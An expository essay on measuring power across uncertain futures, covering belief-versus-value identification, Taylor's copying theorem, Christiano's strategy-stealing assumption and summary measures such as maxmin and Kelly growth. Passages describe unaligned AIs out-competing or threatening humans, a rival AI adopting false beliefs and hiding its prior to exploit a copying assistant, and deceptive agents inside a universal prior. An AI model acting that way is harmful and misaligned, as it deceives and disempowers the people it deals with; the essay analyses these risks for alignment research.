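An earlier proposal does guarantee a unique probability if, in every state, the person prefers some prizes to others. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask people to compare lotteries that assign a stated probability to each combination of prize and state. Because the probabilities are given, the answers depend only on how much the person values each prize in each state. Nora's answers would show that a doubling of energy is worth nine times as much to her under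 green. Dividing her weights of 0.9 and 0.1 by 9 and 1 gives equal numbers, so her probability for each color is 1/2. The method assumes that if two options differ in only one state, she ranks them the same way in her ordinary choices and in these comparisons.

These comparisons can be strange. In Karni and Schmeidler's example, a football fan decides whether to go to the stadium or watch at home. The fan can easily say what they would do given a 15% chance of rain, but they must also compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. No ordinary decision offers that choice. Schervish and colleagues proposed similar hypothetical options, in which a separate random experiment determines both the prize and the state.

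People do sometimes make such choices when they can influence events. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes their chance of survival, and so shows how they compare different probabilities of living. But Mr. Smith can't affect the operation, and Ada and Nora can't affect the sun. Baccelli argues that in these cases no complete solution can rely on choices alone. He accepts that learning what people believe requires hypothetical preferences. Even then, if Mr. Smith wouldn't care about any prize after his wife's death, the method can detect his indifference but can't determine how likely he thinks her death is.

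### Priors as degrees of caring

Everything so far assumes that Nora has a probability, even if it is hard to discover. The cryptographer Wei Dai has questioned this assumption for priors. In a mailing-list message titled *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) described two universes with identical histories until an experiment turns out differently in each. The first has a *measure*, or weight, of 0.9 and the second 0.1. He asked whether to accept a bet that wins $10 in the first and loses $10 in the second. The standard answer is yes, because the first has the greater measure. But if both universes exist, someone who cares equally about what happens in each has no obvious reason to accept.

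In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four meanings for the weights that a prior gives to possible worlds:

- only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is;
- all the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in;
- some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is;
- all the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each one.

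Dai mainly worries that every choice of weights looks arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information. For example, one well-known prior favors worlds that a short computer program could generate, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Dai leans toward the fourth meaning because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this may only turn a hard problem about probability into another hard problem about values.

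A commenter objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. Dai replied that we would have to use moral philosophy to choose the initial weights, just as we do to choose a utility function, and that rationality would still govern what follows from them. Much of the objection remains, because a creationist who cares only about worlds in which a god planted the fossils can accept every fossil as evidence without ever acting differently.

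The commenter also asked why anyone would not simply care about worlds in which all their wishes come true. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds, since we wouldn't start spending all our money on lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds were real. The commenter had once favored simple worlds because doing so seemed to lead mostly to experiences of winning. Dai suggested that this might be how it feels from the inside to care more about simple worlds. The commenter replied that trying wishful thinking when younger had led only to the experience of failure. Dai's replies explain why most people wouldn't adopt a wishful prior, but they don't give someone who already has one a reason to abandon it.

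Matolcsi is sympathetic to defining probabilities through bets but resists treating them as a matter of taste. If a friend gave a 50% chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, he wouldn't treat it like a preference for chocolate over vanilla. He has looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot, although this counts as evidence only if one's prior makes it likely that new rooms resemble old ones. A reader's comment on *Probabilities are not the right concept* adds that people should have reasons for betting as they do, such as expecting better results. If Ada says that her 0.9 is a prediction, we can ask why she expects a green sun, but if it measures how much she cares, we can only ask why green futures matter to her.

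### Power at different times and places

Taylor extended her argument to discount rates and to preferences about which parts of the universe to colonize, comparing them to priors about which times and which locations matter. A power vector can therefore have an entry for each time or place. Suppose Olga and Piet each have 50 to spend on energy for this decade or the next, at a price of 1 per unit. Olga buys 40 units for this decade and 10 for the next, and Piet buys 20 and 30. Olga then has 67% of this decade's energy and 25% of the next decade's.

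Averaging over decades uses the same arithmetic as averaging over states, but both decades will happen, while only one color of sun will. Olga will have 67% and later 25%, so her average summarizes power she will hold at different times. Ada will have either 75% or 12.5%, depending on the sun's color, so her average is a figure she will never hold. People may also be able to move resources between times, for example by storing energy, but Ada can't move energy from a green future to a blue one after the color is known.

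Discount rates raise the identification problem again. Olga gives this decade four times the weight of the next. She might think she has a one in four chance of surviving to the next decade, or she might expect to survive but care a quarter as much about it. A medical examination could correct the belief in the first case, but it would be irrelevant to the preference in the second.

Weights on places can also combine beliefs and preferences. A settler might favor one galaxy because they expect it to contain more energy, or because they want people to live there. An evaluator who distinguishes two colors of sun, two decades and three galaxies needs 12 entries for each agent, one for each combination, but doesn't need to know why an agent values one entry more than another.

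### When the distinction matters

If Nora takes Ada's place in the market with Ben, she has the same 75% of the energy under a green sun and 12.5% under a blue one. We can calculate these shares by counting panels. Her expected share, however, depends on what she believes:

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 12.5% = 43.75%.

Ada expected 68.75% from the same panels. Nora expects less than her half of the spending, which could not happen when the weights were purely beliefs. She accepts a smaller expected share to have more energy where she values it most.

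An evaluator could avoid separating Nora's beliefs from her values by using the weights inferred from her purchases, 0.9 and 0.1. The result would still be 68.75%, but it would measure how well her share is placed for her own purposes rather than the share she expects.

We also have to separate beliefs from preferences when we pool beliefs. If we infer Nora's belief from her purchases and average it with Ben's, the pooled probability of green is 0.6, but the average of their actual beliefs is 0.4. An evaluator who used 0.6 would be treating Nora's concern for green futures as an opinion about how likely they are.

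A long record of evidence can also make Ada's and Nora's purchases diverge. Suppose the sun's color is drawn independently each year, with a true probability of 0.6 for green, and both women eventually learn this. With 50 to spend each year, Ada would then buy 30 green panels and 20 blue. Nora would buy about 47 green and 3 blue, because she would still care nine times as much about green. A trader with accurate beliefs and no preference between the colors would gain wealth at Nora's expense, but Nora would not be making a mistake.

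Anyone trying to help them therefore needs to know whether their weights express beliefs or preferences. Suppose an assistant learns that the probability of green is 1/2 and can exchange a holding of (45, 5) for (25, 25). Once Ada accepts the correction, she values (45, 5) the same as 15 units under either sun, so the exchange would make her much better off. Nora already believed the probability was 1/2. She values (45, 5) the same as about 36 units under either sun, so the exchange would make her much worse off.

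## Can an agent keep its share of power without settling what to believe?

Taylor suggested that if an assistant can't learn what its user believes about the sun, it could copy everyone else's mix of panels. If 60% of all panels absorb green, it should put 60% of the user's solar budget into green panels and 40% into blue ones. She called this a conservative strategy because the user loses no relative power whichever color the sun turns.

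Suppose a newcomer, Rosa, has 10 to spend and no opinion about the sun. Ada and Ben already own 60 green panels and 40 blue ones between them, so Rosa buys 6 green and 4 blue. Her share of the energy is

$$\frac{6}{60+6}=\frac{4}{40+4}=\frac{1}{11}$$

under either sun, which is also her share of the total spending. Both entries in her power vector are the same, so her expected share is 1/11 under any prior. Ada and Ben therefore agree about how powerful Rosa is, even though they disagree about which of the two of them is ahead.

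Copying protects Rosa's share but not her amount of energy, which is 6 units under a green sun and 4 under a blue one. An even split would guarantee her 5 units, but her share would be 7.7% under a green sun and 11.1% under a blue one.

Taylor stated the rule in terms of panels, which works when both types cost the same. If green panels cost twice as much, Ada and Ben would get only 30 panels for their 60, and 43% of all panels would absorb green. If Rosa then put 43% of her budget into green, she would get 6.7% of the green energy and 12.5% of the blue. She should instead copy how other people divide their money. With 60% of her budget in green, she gets 3 of 33 green panels and 4 of 44 blue ones, which is 1/11 of each.

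She also has to keep watching the others. If Ben later exchanged 10 of his green panels for blue ones, Rosa's share would become 10.7% under green and 7.4% under blue. She could restore both shares to 1/11 by swapping one of her green panels for a blue one, but only if she still had time to trade.

### What copying costs

If Rosa had good evidence that green had a probability of 0.9, she could do better than copy. With logarithmic utility, she would buy 9 green panels and 1 blue. Her share would be 13% under green and 2.4% under blue, for an expected share of about 12%, compared with 9.1% from copying. To do as well by copying, she would need a budget of about 12.5 instead of 10. If the evidence supported a probability of only 0.65, she would need just 10.05, because 0.65 is close to the 60% that other people already spend on green.

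The same trade-off appears when people bet every year. If Rosa always copied the wealth-weighted average of everyone's probabilities, she would keep her 1/11 share forever, even as Cara, who knew the true probability, took nearly everything Ada and Ben owned. But Rosa would gain nothing from Ada's and Ben's mistakes.

A reader of Taylor's post asked whether the user's AI should copy a rival AI with much stranger beliefs. Suppose the rival gives a high probability to P = NP, which roughly means that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check, and spends all its resources searching for a fast method. Taylor replied that copying it would be fine if both AIs spent the same percentage of their resources. The user's AI could expect to gain more by not searching, but it wouldn't lose relative power by searching, and people could later change its design, including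 its prior.

This answer works against a single rival. With several, the user's AI has to match the fraction of their combined resources that they spend. Suppose the user and two rivals each have 100, and one rival spends 90 on the search while the other spends nothing. If the user's AI also spends 90 and the search fails, the user has 10 of the remaining 120, or about 8%. The rivals together spent 45% of their resources, so the user's AI should spend 45 instead. The user then has 55 of the remaining 165, or a third, if the search fails, and has contributed a third of the spending if it succeeds. Christiano's influence-weighted average of the rivals' beliefs serves the same purpose.

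### A guarantee for large groups

Taylor then asked how much power a group could guarantee itself in a wider class of contests. In a *unit-sum game*, each of *n* players chooses an action $a_i$ and receives a share $s_i$ of a fixed total. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on an unknown variable *x*, such as the color of the sun:

$$s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=1.$$

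The game is *symmetric* if, whenever two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. A *coalition* is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. The panel market fits this description if every player has a budget of 10 and someone buys panels of each color. Ada and Ben are then coalitions of five players each, and Rosa is a single player.

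Rosa kept her share although she was only one player in eleven. Taylor proved that small groups can't do this in every game. For any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any coalition with more than half the players can expect at least 1 − ε of the total.

To build such a game, let players choose among *k* numbered actions, where 1/*k* is no larger than ε. Those who choose the most popular action split the total evenly, and the lowest number wins a tie. The majority picks an action at random and all its members choose it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has a 1/*k* chance of choosing the same action. Even then, an outsider gets at most 2/*n*, because more than half the players are sharing the total. There are at most *n*/2 outsiders, so together they expect no more than

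$$\frac{n}{2}\times\frac{1}{k}\times\frac{2}{n}=\frac{1}{k}\le\varepsilon.$$

With three players against two and 100 possible actions, the two outsiders can expect at most 0.5% of the total between them. They would like to copy the majority, but they don't know which action it has picked, and a near miss earns nothing. Rosa, by contrast, could see what other people had bought, and even a rough copy of their mix would have given her about her share.

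Large coalitions do have a general guarantee, which we can call the copying theorem. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. In any symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total for every value of *x*, if it knows the outsiders' policy, the rule they use to choose their actions.

A coalition of six players facing three outsiders can divide into two teams of three, with each team choosing its actions by the outsiders' own rule. If the rule involves chance, each team makes its own random draw. The two teams and the outsiders are then interchangeable, so all three groups expect the same share, 1/3, whether the sun is green or blue. The coalition therefore expects 2/3. In general, the coalition forms *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the group of outsiders. Any members left over can do whatever they like, since nobody's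 share can be negative.

This guarantee covers the whole power vector. The coalition of six expects at least 2/3 under both green and blue, so a judge with any prior expects it to get at least 2/3. Taylor thought this was good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems turn out to share human values. Under the theorem's assumptions, those systems could secure a large part of the universe's resources without good priors about *x*.

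Taylor also considered spying. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large group may be unable to keep its random choices secret. That would ruin the majority's plan in the game with numbered actions, where all its members have to share one secret. The strategy in the copying theorem is safer, because members need to share secrets only within teams, and no team is larger than the group of outsiders. Against a single outsider, each team has one member, so nobody needs to communicate.

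More communication can still help a coalition do better than its guarantee. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, study symmetric games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others. They distinguish the game's value at a symmetric equilibrium from its values when the coalition plays its best with partial communication and with full communication. We can't tell which of these three values applies by counting the coalition's members.

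A harder problem is that the copying theorem assumes every player has the same actions and that these work equally well for everyone. The best way to gain resources often depends on where someone is. A fishing village gains nothing by buying the same drills as a mining town. Taylor suggested treating an action as a rule that turns an agent's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The village could then copy a rule like "buy equipment for whatever is nearby". But she did not know how to work out such a rule from another agent's behavior.

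### A majority that loses

The copying theorem's guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players has more than 1/2 of them but less than 2/3, so the theorem guarantees it only 1/2. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that some majorities can't do better than this guarantee.

In his example, five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the less popular color win, and each loser pays 1, which the winners split evenly. Two of the players agree to choose different colors, and the other three also work together.

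| What the three choose | Total for the two | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|
| All the same color | +3 | −3 |
| Two of one color and one of the other | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The three lose even if they can see the pair's choices before making their own. To turn this into a unit-sum game, we add 1 to each player's result and divide by five. The winners then split the total evenly and the losers get nothing. Under these rules, the three can get at most 1/2 of the total, which is the share the copying theorem guarantees them.

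The same thing happens in larger games with more colors. Suppose 299 players choose among 100 colors, and those who choose the least popular colors split the total. A minority of 100 players can put one player on each color. The least popular colors have at most two players each, since three on every color would require 300 players, so the minority makes up at least half of the winners. The other 199 are almost two thirds of the players, but they can't get more than half of the total.

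A commenter pointed out that the majority of three in the five-player game loses because it can't divide evenly between the two colors, not because it is a majority. With seven players, a coalition of four can put two members on each color and always get at least 2/3 of the total. Two members of the coalition of three could also abandon the third, choose different colors and keep what they win. Each pair would then get half, and the abandoned player would get nothing. None of this depends on the unknown variable *x*, so the number of players in a coalition can be a poor measure of its power even when nobody disagrees about the future.

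### Flexible influence as one quantity

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, extended the idea of copying to the competition between people and AI. The name comes from an argument about symmetric board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that was certain to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

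Christiano's assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which they can use for whatever they turn out to want. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the influence should end up with about 99%, whatever their rivals plan.

The assumption goes far beyond what Taylor proved. It applies to groups of any size, while small groups get almost nothing in her game with numbered actions. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that it was more a goal than an assumption, since the idea was to make it true. Christiano said he had meant it as something to assume when arguing, for example, that a particular AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome, but he agreed that the goal needed a better name. Dai also thought that people, including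 himself, sometimes confused gaining a similar amount of influence with getting a good outcome.

Talking about a "similar amount" of influence assumes that influence has a single scale. Ada's and Ben's holdings show why this is a problem, since each thinks their own are worth more. But the better people can copy their rivals, the less harm there is in treating influence as one quantity. If people with 90 to spend copy a rival who spends 8 on green and 2 on blue, they spend 72 on green and 18 on blue, and have 90% of the energy under either sun. One figure then describes everyone's position, as it does for shareholders in a single company.

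### Strategies people can't copy

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many are practical problems, such as the difficulty of building AI systems that pursue goals when success is hard to check. Others affect whether a single number for influence is useful at all.

The outcome of bargaining can depend on what each side values. Taylor's games have a fixed total, but in a real conflict one side can threaten to destroy part of it. Suppose people and an AI each control 50 units of resources and could fight a war over them. People would value the result of the war as much as having 10 units. The AI cares less about what the war would destroy, so it would value the result as much as having 40. In a peaceful deal over the 100 units, the AI would therefore insist on at least 40, and people would accept as little as 10. If they split the remaining 50 evenly, the AI gets 65 units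 and people get 35. People could make the same threat, but it would be less convincing because they would lose more by carrying it out.

Recklessness also gives some groups an advantage. Imagine a project that would give its owner another 5% of the world's resources but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. A group that owns 5% would expect

0.9 × 10% = 9%

and would want to try it. A group that owns 60% would expect 0.9 × 65% = 58.5%, so it would be better off without the project. The large group can't profitably copy the small one. A power vector made of shares would also miss the danger, because nobody has a share of anything if nothing is left. We would have to look at the amounts.

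People may also care less than an AI does about the distant future. Christiano suggested considering only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, so that a person who cares less about it than average would count for less. He thought this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai found this too glib, because if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe has to offer.

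Dai also wasn't sure that the loss would happen only once. Suppose people and an AI each have 100 units of resources, and people spend 20 on present needs while the AI saves everything. People's share falls to 80 out of 180, or 44%, and stays there if they save the rest. But if they spend a fifth of what they have left every decade, their share falls below 10% after ten decades. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people misunderstanding or neglecting the long-term future, for example by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

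Dai also objected that people may not understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its user would then repeat the user's mistakes. Christiano answered that users would need to ask only for flexible influence and continued control over it. The AI he had in mind would value resources using everything unaligned AIs know about which ones are helpful, even if the user couldn't tell. This may settle which resources to collect when the rivals have better information, but not what to do when the rivals themselves disagree only because their priors differ.

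### Equal skill at every goal

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version of strategy-stealing that applies to a single AI system or training method. It measures *optimization power*, using an earlier definition by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Take a distribution over possible actions and find the fraction *q* of them that are at least as good for some goal as the action the system took. The system's optimization power for that goal is

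$$-\log_2 q$$

bits. For example, an action that only one in eight would match or beat is worth 3 bits.

Hubinger measured a whole system, rather than one action, by comparing it with a *quantilizer*, a procedure that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of actions. If picking from the top eighth does just as well as the system, the system has 3 bits of optimization power. He called a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have about the same optimization power for every goal people might want to give them.

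Hubinger's example is an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he presumably also wants the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he might give it more and more power without realizing that those goals will suffer. Competition might also force him to give it that power. This can happen even if every AI system is trying to do what someone wants.

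Optimization power compares each action with the alternatives for the same goal, so it puts easy and hard goals on the same scale, unlike Christiano's first definition of the control problem. Hubinger suggested a distribution that favors simple behavior, but a commenter pointed out that a system with a complicated goal would then score higher just because its program had to describe the goal. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this.

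But the scale also depends on beliefs about the future. Suppose the goal is to produce energy, and a system with 10 to spend buys a whole number of green panels from 0 to 10 and spends the rest on blue ones. If all 11 purchases are equally likely in the distribution, buying only green scores log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, under Ada's prior because it is the best choice, but zero under Ben's because it is the worst.

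We can avoid this by giving the system separate goals for separate states. For the goal of having as much energy as possible if the sun turns green, buying only green panels scores 3.5 bits under either prior. A system that was good at preparing for a green sun and bad at preparing for a blue one would then fail Hubinger's test, and Ada and Ben would agree that it failed.

### Rivals that choose their beliefs

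A rival who knows that a user's AI copies the rival's prior might adopt a false belief on purpose. A commenter on Taylor's post described how this could work. The rival looks for a claim that, if true, would mean the rival would probably win a future war, and whose likelihood the AI can't ask the user about. The rival then adopts a high probability for the claim, waits for the AI to do the same, and proposes a deal that greatly favors the rival.

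Suppose both AIs initially give the claim a 10% probability. The rival would have a 90% chance of winning a war if the claim were true and a 50% chance otherwise, so both put its overall chance at 54%. If both then raise the claim's probability to 90% and nothing else changes, they will put the rival's chance at 86%. Ignoring the cost of the war, the user's AI might now accept little more than 14% of the resources, when it would previously have held out for 46%.

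Taylor replied that the rival had in effect designed a successor with a strange prior. In Taylor's view, the user's AI should compete with the original rival and use that rival's prior, since the original didn't necessarily expect to win. The commenter objected that if the user's AI updates its prior as power shifts, as Christiano had proposed, it will switch to the successor's prior when the rival hands over its resources. The commenter added that the rival could also hide its original prior and pretend that it had always been the successor.

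Taylor said she wasn't sure how to handle continuing shifts in power. If the rival had strange beliefs from the start, she would try to build an aligned counterpart to the whole process that produced it. Ideally, the user's AI would end up with matching strange beliefs about itself. For example, if the rival wrongly thought it owned a lot of resources, the user's AI would wrongly think the same about itself. Taylor called this idea "pretty sketchy".

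An AI that became as overconfident as its rival would stop giving it easy concessions, but could make peace harder. If each AI thought it had an 86% chance of winning a war, their estimates would add up to 172%, and they could agree on how to divide resources only if war were very destructive.

Much of the trouble comes from negotiating on the basis of a copied prior. Rosa copied what other people bought, not what they said they believed, so Ada couldn't have misled her about the sun without spending money on green panels. An AI that copied only investments would be harder to fool, but it would need another way to decide which deals to accept.

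Copying investments also fails if an AI wants to help a person but nobody else has invested in the questions most important to that person. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that different agents may need to predict different facts. For example, an AI might need to predict something about its own program that is useless to anybody else.

This matters more if the AI's prior can be wrong on exactly those questions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses this danger for the universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. In its example, people ask a prediction program what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and then act on the answer. Some explanations the program considers may contain agents who want to influence what people do. These agents could make accurate predictions until the answer affected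 something important to humans, and then make a bad one.

Taylor accepted the objection. She thought of these agents as further rivals to the user's AI, and said that working out their prior would require more analysis.

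## Which single number should be reported if a decision requires one?

A power vector leaves some owners unranked, but some decisions require a ranking. For example, a regulator that wants to cap any one owner's power needs a single figure to compare with the cap. Several figures can summarize the same vector, and they can rank the same owners differently.

Suppose all agents together own 600 green panels and 400 blue ones, and each panel costs 1. Three of the agents have spent 100 each. Sami shares Ada's prior and owns (90, 10). Tess has no opinion about the sun, so she copied the overall mix, as Rosa did, and owns (60, 40). Uma considers the two colors equally likely and owns (50, 50).

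| | Sami | Tess | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share if green | 15% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Share if blue | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Expected share, Ada's prior (0.9 for green) | 13.75% | 10% | 8.75% |
| Expected share, Ben's prior (0.3) | 6.25% | 10% | 11.25% |
| Expected share, pooled belief (0.6) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest share in any state | 2.5% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 7.3% | 10% | 9.8% |

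The geometric mean raises each share to the power of its state's weight and multiplies the results. Sami's is $15^{0.6}\times 2.5^{0.4}$, or about 7.3%. The geometric mean is lower than the expected share with the same weights, unless the share is the same in every state. Since all three owners have an expected share of 10% at these weights, the geometric mean ranks them by how even their shares are across states.

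### Expected shares

An owner's expected share under their own prior helps predict what that owner will do, such as which deals they will accept. But it hides other people's disagreement and favors confident owners. Sami's own estimate is 13.75% and Uma's is 10.4%, although they spent the same amount. Sami could also raise her figure to 15% without buying anything, by claiming to be certain of a green sun.

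A rival's prior is more useful for predicting how the rival will treat the owner. Ben puts Sami's share at 6.25%, so he may not think she is worth bargaining with. She could bluff by exchanging her panels for 10 green and 90 blue, which would raise Ben's estimate to 16.25% but lower her own to 3.75%.

The pooled belief suits an evaluator who wants to give several people's opinions some weight. Here it produces a tie, which a small change in the pooled probability would break. At 0.61, Sami is slightly ahead of Tess, who is slightly ahead of Uma. At 0.59, the order reverses. Anyone whose opinion counts toward the average could therefore choose the winner by exaggerating a little.

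### The worst case

An owner's smallest share across all states is the share they are sure to have, whichever color the sun turns. This figure needs no probabilities, but it ignores any larger share the owner has in other states.

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a more general version of this rule a foundation in decision theory. In their model, *maxmin expected utility*, an agent has a set *C* of priors and a utility function *u*, and values a holding *x* at

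$$\min_{p\in C}\sum_s p(s)\,u(x(s)).$$

This is the holding's lowest expected utility under any prior in the set *C*. If *C* contains every possible prior and utility is the owner's share, it equals the owner's smallest share in any state, because one of the priors gives the worst state probability 1.

They proved that a ranking has this form exactly when it compares every pair consistently, is continuous, never ranks an option below another that is no better in any state, and meets two further conditions. One is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The other is that mixing two options with the same *certain* option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option.

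Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, illustrate why the usual requirement may be too strong. Someone who knows nothing about two states might consider (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good. Mixing each half and half with (1, 0) leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (1/2, 1/2), which removes the uncertainty. The person could then reasonably prefer the second mixture.

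The same paper connects the worst case to the unanimity order. A person can justify some rankings to everyone, because every prior under consideration supports them, but must often choose between options that these rankings don't compare. Gilboa and colleagues require the final ranking to keep all the rankings the person can justify. They add a condition called *caution*, by which an uncertain option ranks above a certain one only if it is at least as good under every prior. With some standard conditions, these requirements lead to maxmin expected utility with the same set of priors as the unanimity order.

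Tess's share is certain to be 10%. Ben expects a smaller share than that from Sami's panels, and Ada expects a smaller share from Uma's, so Tess ranks at least as high as both when we cautiously compare their lowest expected shares. If the set contains every probability of green from 0.3 to 0.9, those shares are 6.25% for Sami, 10% for Tess and 8.75% for Uma.

Taking the lowest expected share over every possible prior, instead of only the judges' priors, can produce a ranking that contradicts every judge's. Suppose Victor, another owner, has 300 green panels and no blue ones, which gives him half the green energy and none of the blue. Ada expects him to have 45% of the energy and Ben expects 15%, so both rank him above Tess. His lowest expected share is 15% if only Ada's and Ben's priors count, which keeps him above her, but it falls to zero if every possible prior counts, which puts him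 below her.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that critics often find the worst case too extreme. Without the condition of caution, the final ranking can use a smaller set of priors, and if only one is left, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. They compare deciding which priors the evidence allows to choosing a significance level for a statistical test. Owners could lobby the evaluator over this choice. If Sami persuaded the evaluator to ignore every probability below 0.6, her lowest expected share would rise to 10%, the same as Tess's.

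The worst case also depends on whether we measure shares or amounts. Like Rosa, Tess has protected her share of the energy but not the amount she gets, so Uma has the largest guaranteed amount, at 50 units.

Guaranteeing an amount can leave an agent with less in the long run. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 paper by Condie on traders who follow the maxmin rule in markets where the total varies between states. If the true probabilities lie inside such a trader's set of priors, the trader eventually loses out to rivals who maximize expected utility and have correct beliefs. A trader who holds the same amount in every state gives up the extra return that others earn for bearing risk.

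### Long-run growth

The geometric mean is useful when power compounds. Suppose the sun's color is drawn every year with a 0.6 chance of green, everyone reinvests, and the market always spends 60% on green because Sami, Tess and Uma are too small to affect it. Sami's share is then multiplied by 1.5 after a green year and by 0.25 after a blue one. After ten years, six of them green, Sami has lost 96% of her share and Uma has lost 18%, while Tess has lost nothing.

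These losses follow from the geometric means, since 7.3% is 0.73 times Sami's original 10%, and 0.73 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.04. In general, an owner who makes up a fraction *w* of total spending and divides their money in proportions α has a geometric mean of

$$w\,e^{-I_m(\alpha)},$$

where *m* gives the market's proportions, which also serve as the weights, and $I_m(\alpha)$ is the relative entropy between the two. It is zero for Tess, 0.02 for Uma and 0.31 for Sami.

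Sami's *expected* share doesn't fall over the ten years. More than a third of it comes from the 0.6% chance that every year is green.

The case for using growth goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which introduced the betting rule that Ada, Ben and Cara follow. Kelly expected a gambler who uses the rule to come out ahead in the long run because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. This reasoning does not depend on how much the gambler values money. Economists also call the rule the growth-optimal strategy, among other names (Thorp, 2006).

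Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, whereas market prices respond to what traders do. Even so, *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that markets select among investment rules by the expected growth rate of the wealth share each rule produces.

Kelly also described a case in which the rule fails. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected winnings each time. By the same reasoning, the geometric mean is a poor summary of power that an owner uses up each year. The argument about growth also doesn't apply to Taylor's sun, which changes color only once, so the geometric mean needs a different justification there, such as logarithmic utility. If Sami has logarithmic utility, she would consider her panels as good as a guaranteed share of 12.5%, the geometric mean weighted by her own prior.

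Even for repeated bets, economists have disagreed about how much the argument proves. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, rejected the idea that the rule nearly maximizes expected utility for any utility function if the sequence is long enough. In Ross's (1999) summary of the objection, other choices can be rational even if the rule almost certainly wins in the end. Someone who cares only about their expected share has no reason to prefer Tess's position to Sami's, however many years pass. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, lists maximizing the median among the rule's good properties. This supports using the geometric mean to describe a typical outcome, regardless of what the owner should want.

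The typical outcome may take a long time to emerge. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that this can happen with risky investments, such as many business ventures. It can also happen when two holdings are similar. Tess would have only a 63% chance of being ahead of Uma after ten years, and that chance would take roughly 260 years to reach 95%.

Owners may also care more about their share of wealth than about the amount they have. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) found that the Kelly rule maximizes relative wealth only under certain conditions, and that an investor's initial share matters a great deal. For example, suppose one owner knows that green has a probability of 0.6, and everyone else splits their money evenly between the colors. To maximize their expected share after one round, an owner with 1% of the wealth should put everything into green, while an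 owner with half the wealth should put in about 60%, close to the Kelly rule. An owner with 99% should put in 55%, because they already have nearly all the green energy and would lose more under blue.

The geometric mean is also easy to manipulate when a share is close to zero. Victor's geometric mean is zero because he has no blue panels, just as it would be if he owned nothing. Swapping one of his 300 green panels for a blue one would raise it to 6%.

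### Choosing how cautious to be

Expected share, the geometric mean and the smallest share all belong to one family. Let *x(s)* be an owner's share in state *s* and *p(s)* the weight on that state. For any number ρ except zero, define

$$M_\rho=\left(\sum_s p(s)\,x(s)^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}.$$

Setting ρ to −1 gives the expected share. The result approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches zero, and the smallest share as ρ grows without limit. With ρ = 1 and a probability of 0.6 for green, Sami scores 5%, Tess 10% and Uma 9.6%.

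Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same family from axioms about how a robot should combine human power across uncertain futures. They measure power in bits. If an owner's power in each state is the logarithm of the owner's share, their formulas rank holdings in the same order as $M_\rho$. Their axioms allow ρ to be positive, negative or zero, and Heitzig and Potham choose a positive value because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. Choosing ρ doesn't determine whose prior the robot should use.

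Any of these figures becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximize it. Heitzig and Potham therefore have their robot favor actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest, in case the measure misses something important about power.

### Dividing the future into states

The result also depends on which states the evaluator lists. Suppose the blue sun could be light or dark, and each blue panel works under only one shade, with 200 panels for each. Uma owns 25 of each kind, but Tess owns 35 for light blue and 5 for dark blue. Tess's 10% share under blue was an average of 17.5% and 2.5%. Listing the shades separately lowers her smallest share from 10% to 2.5%, which puts her behind Uma. If each shade has a probability of 0.2, her geometric mean also falls, to 8.5%, but her expected share is still 10%.

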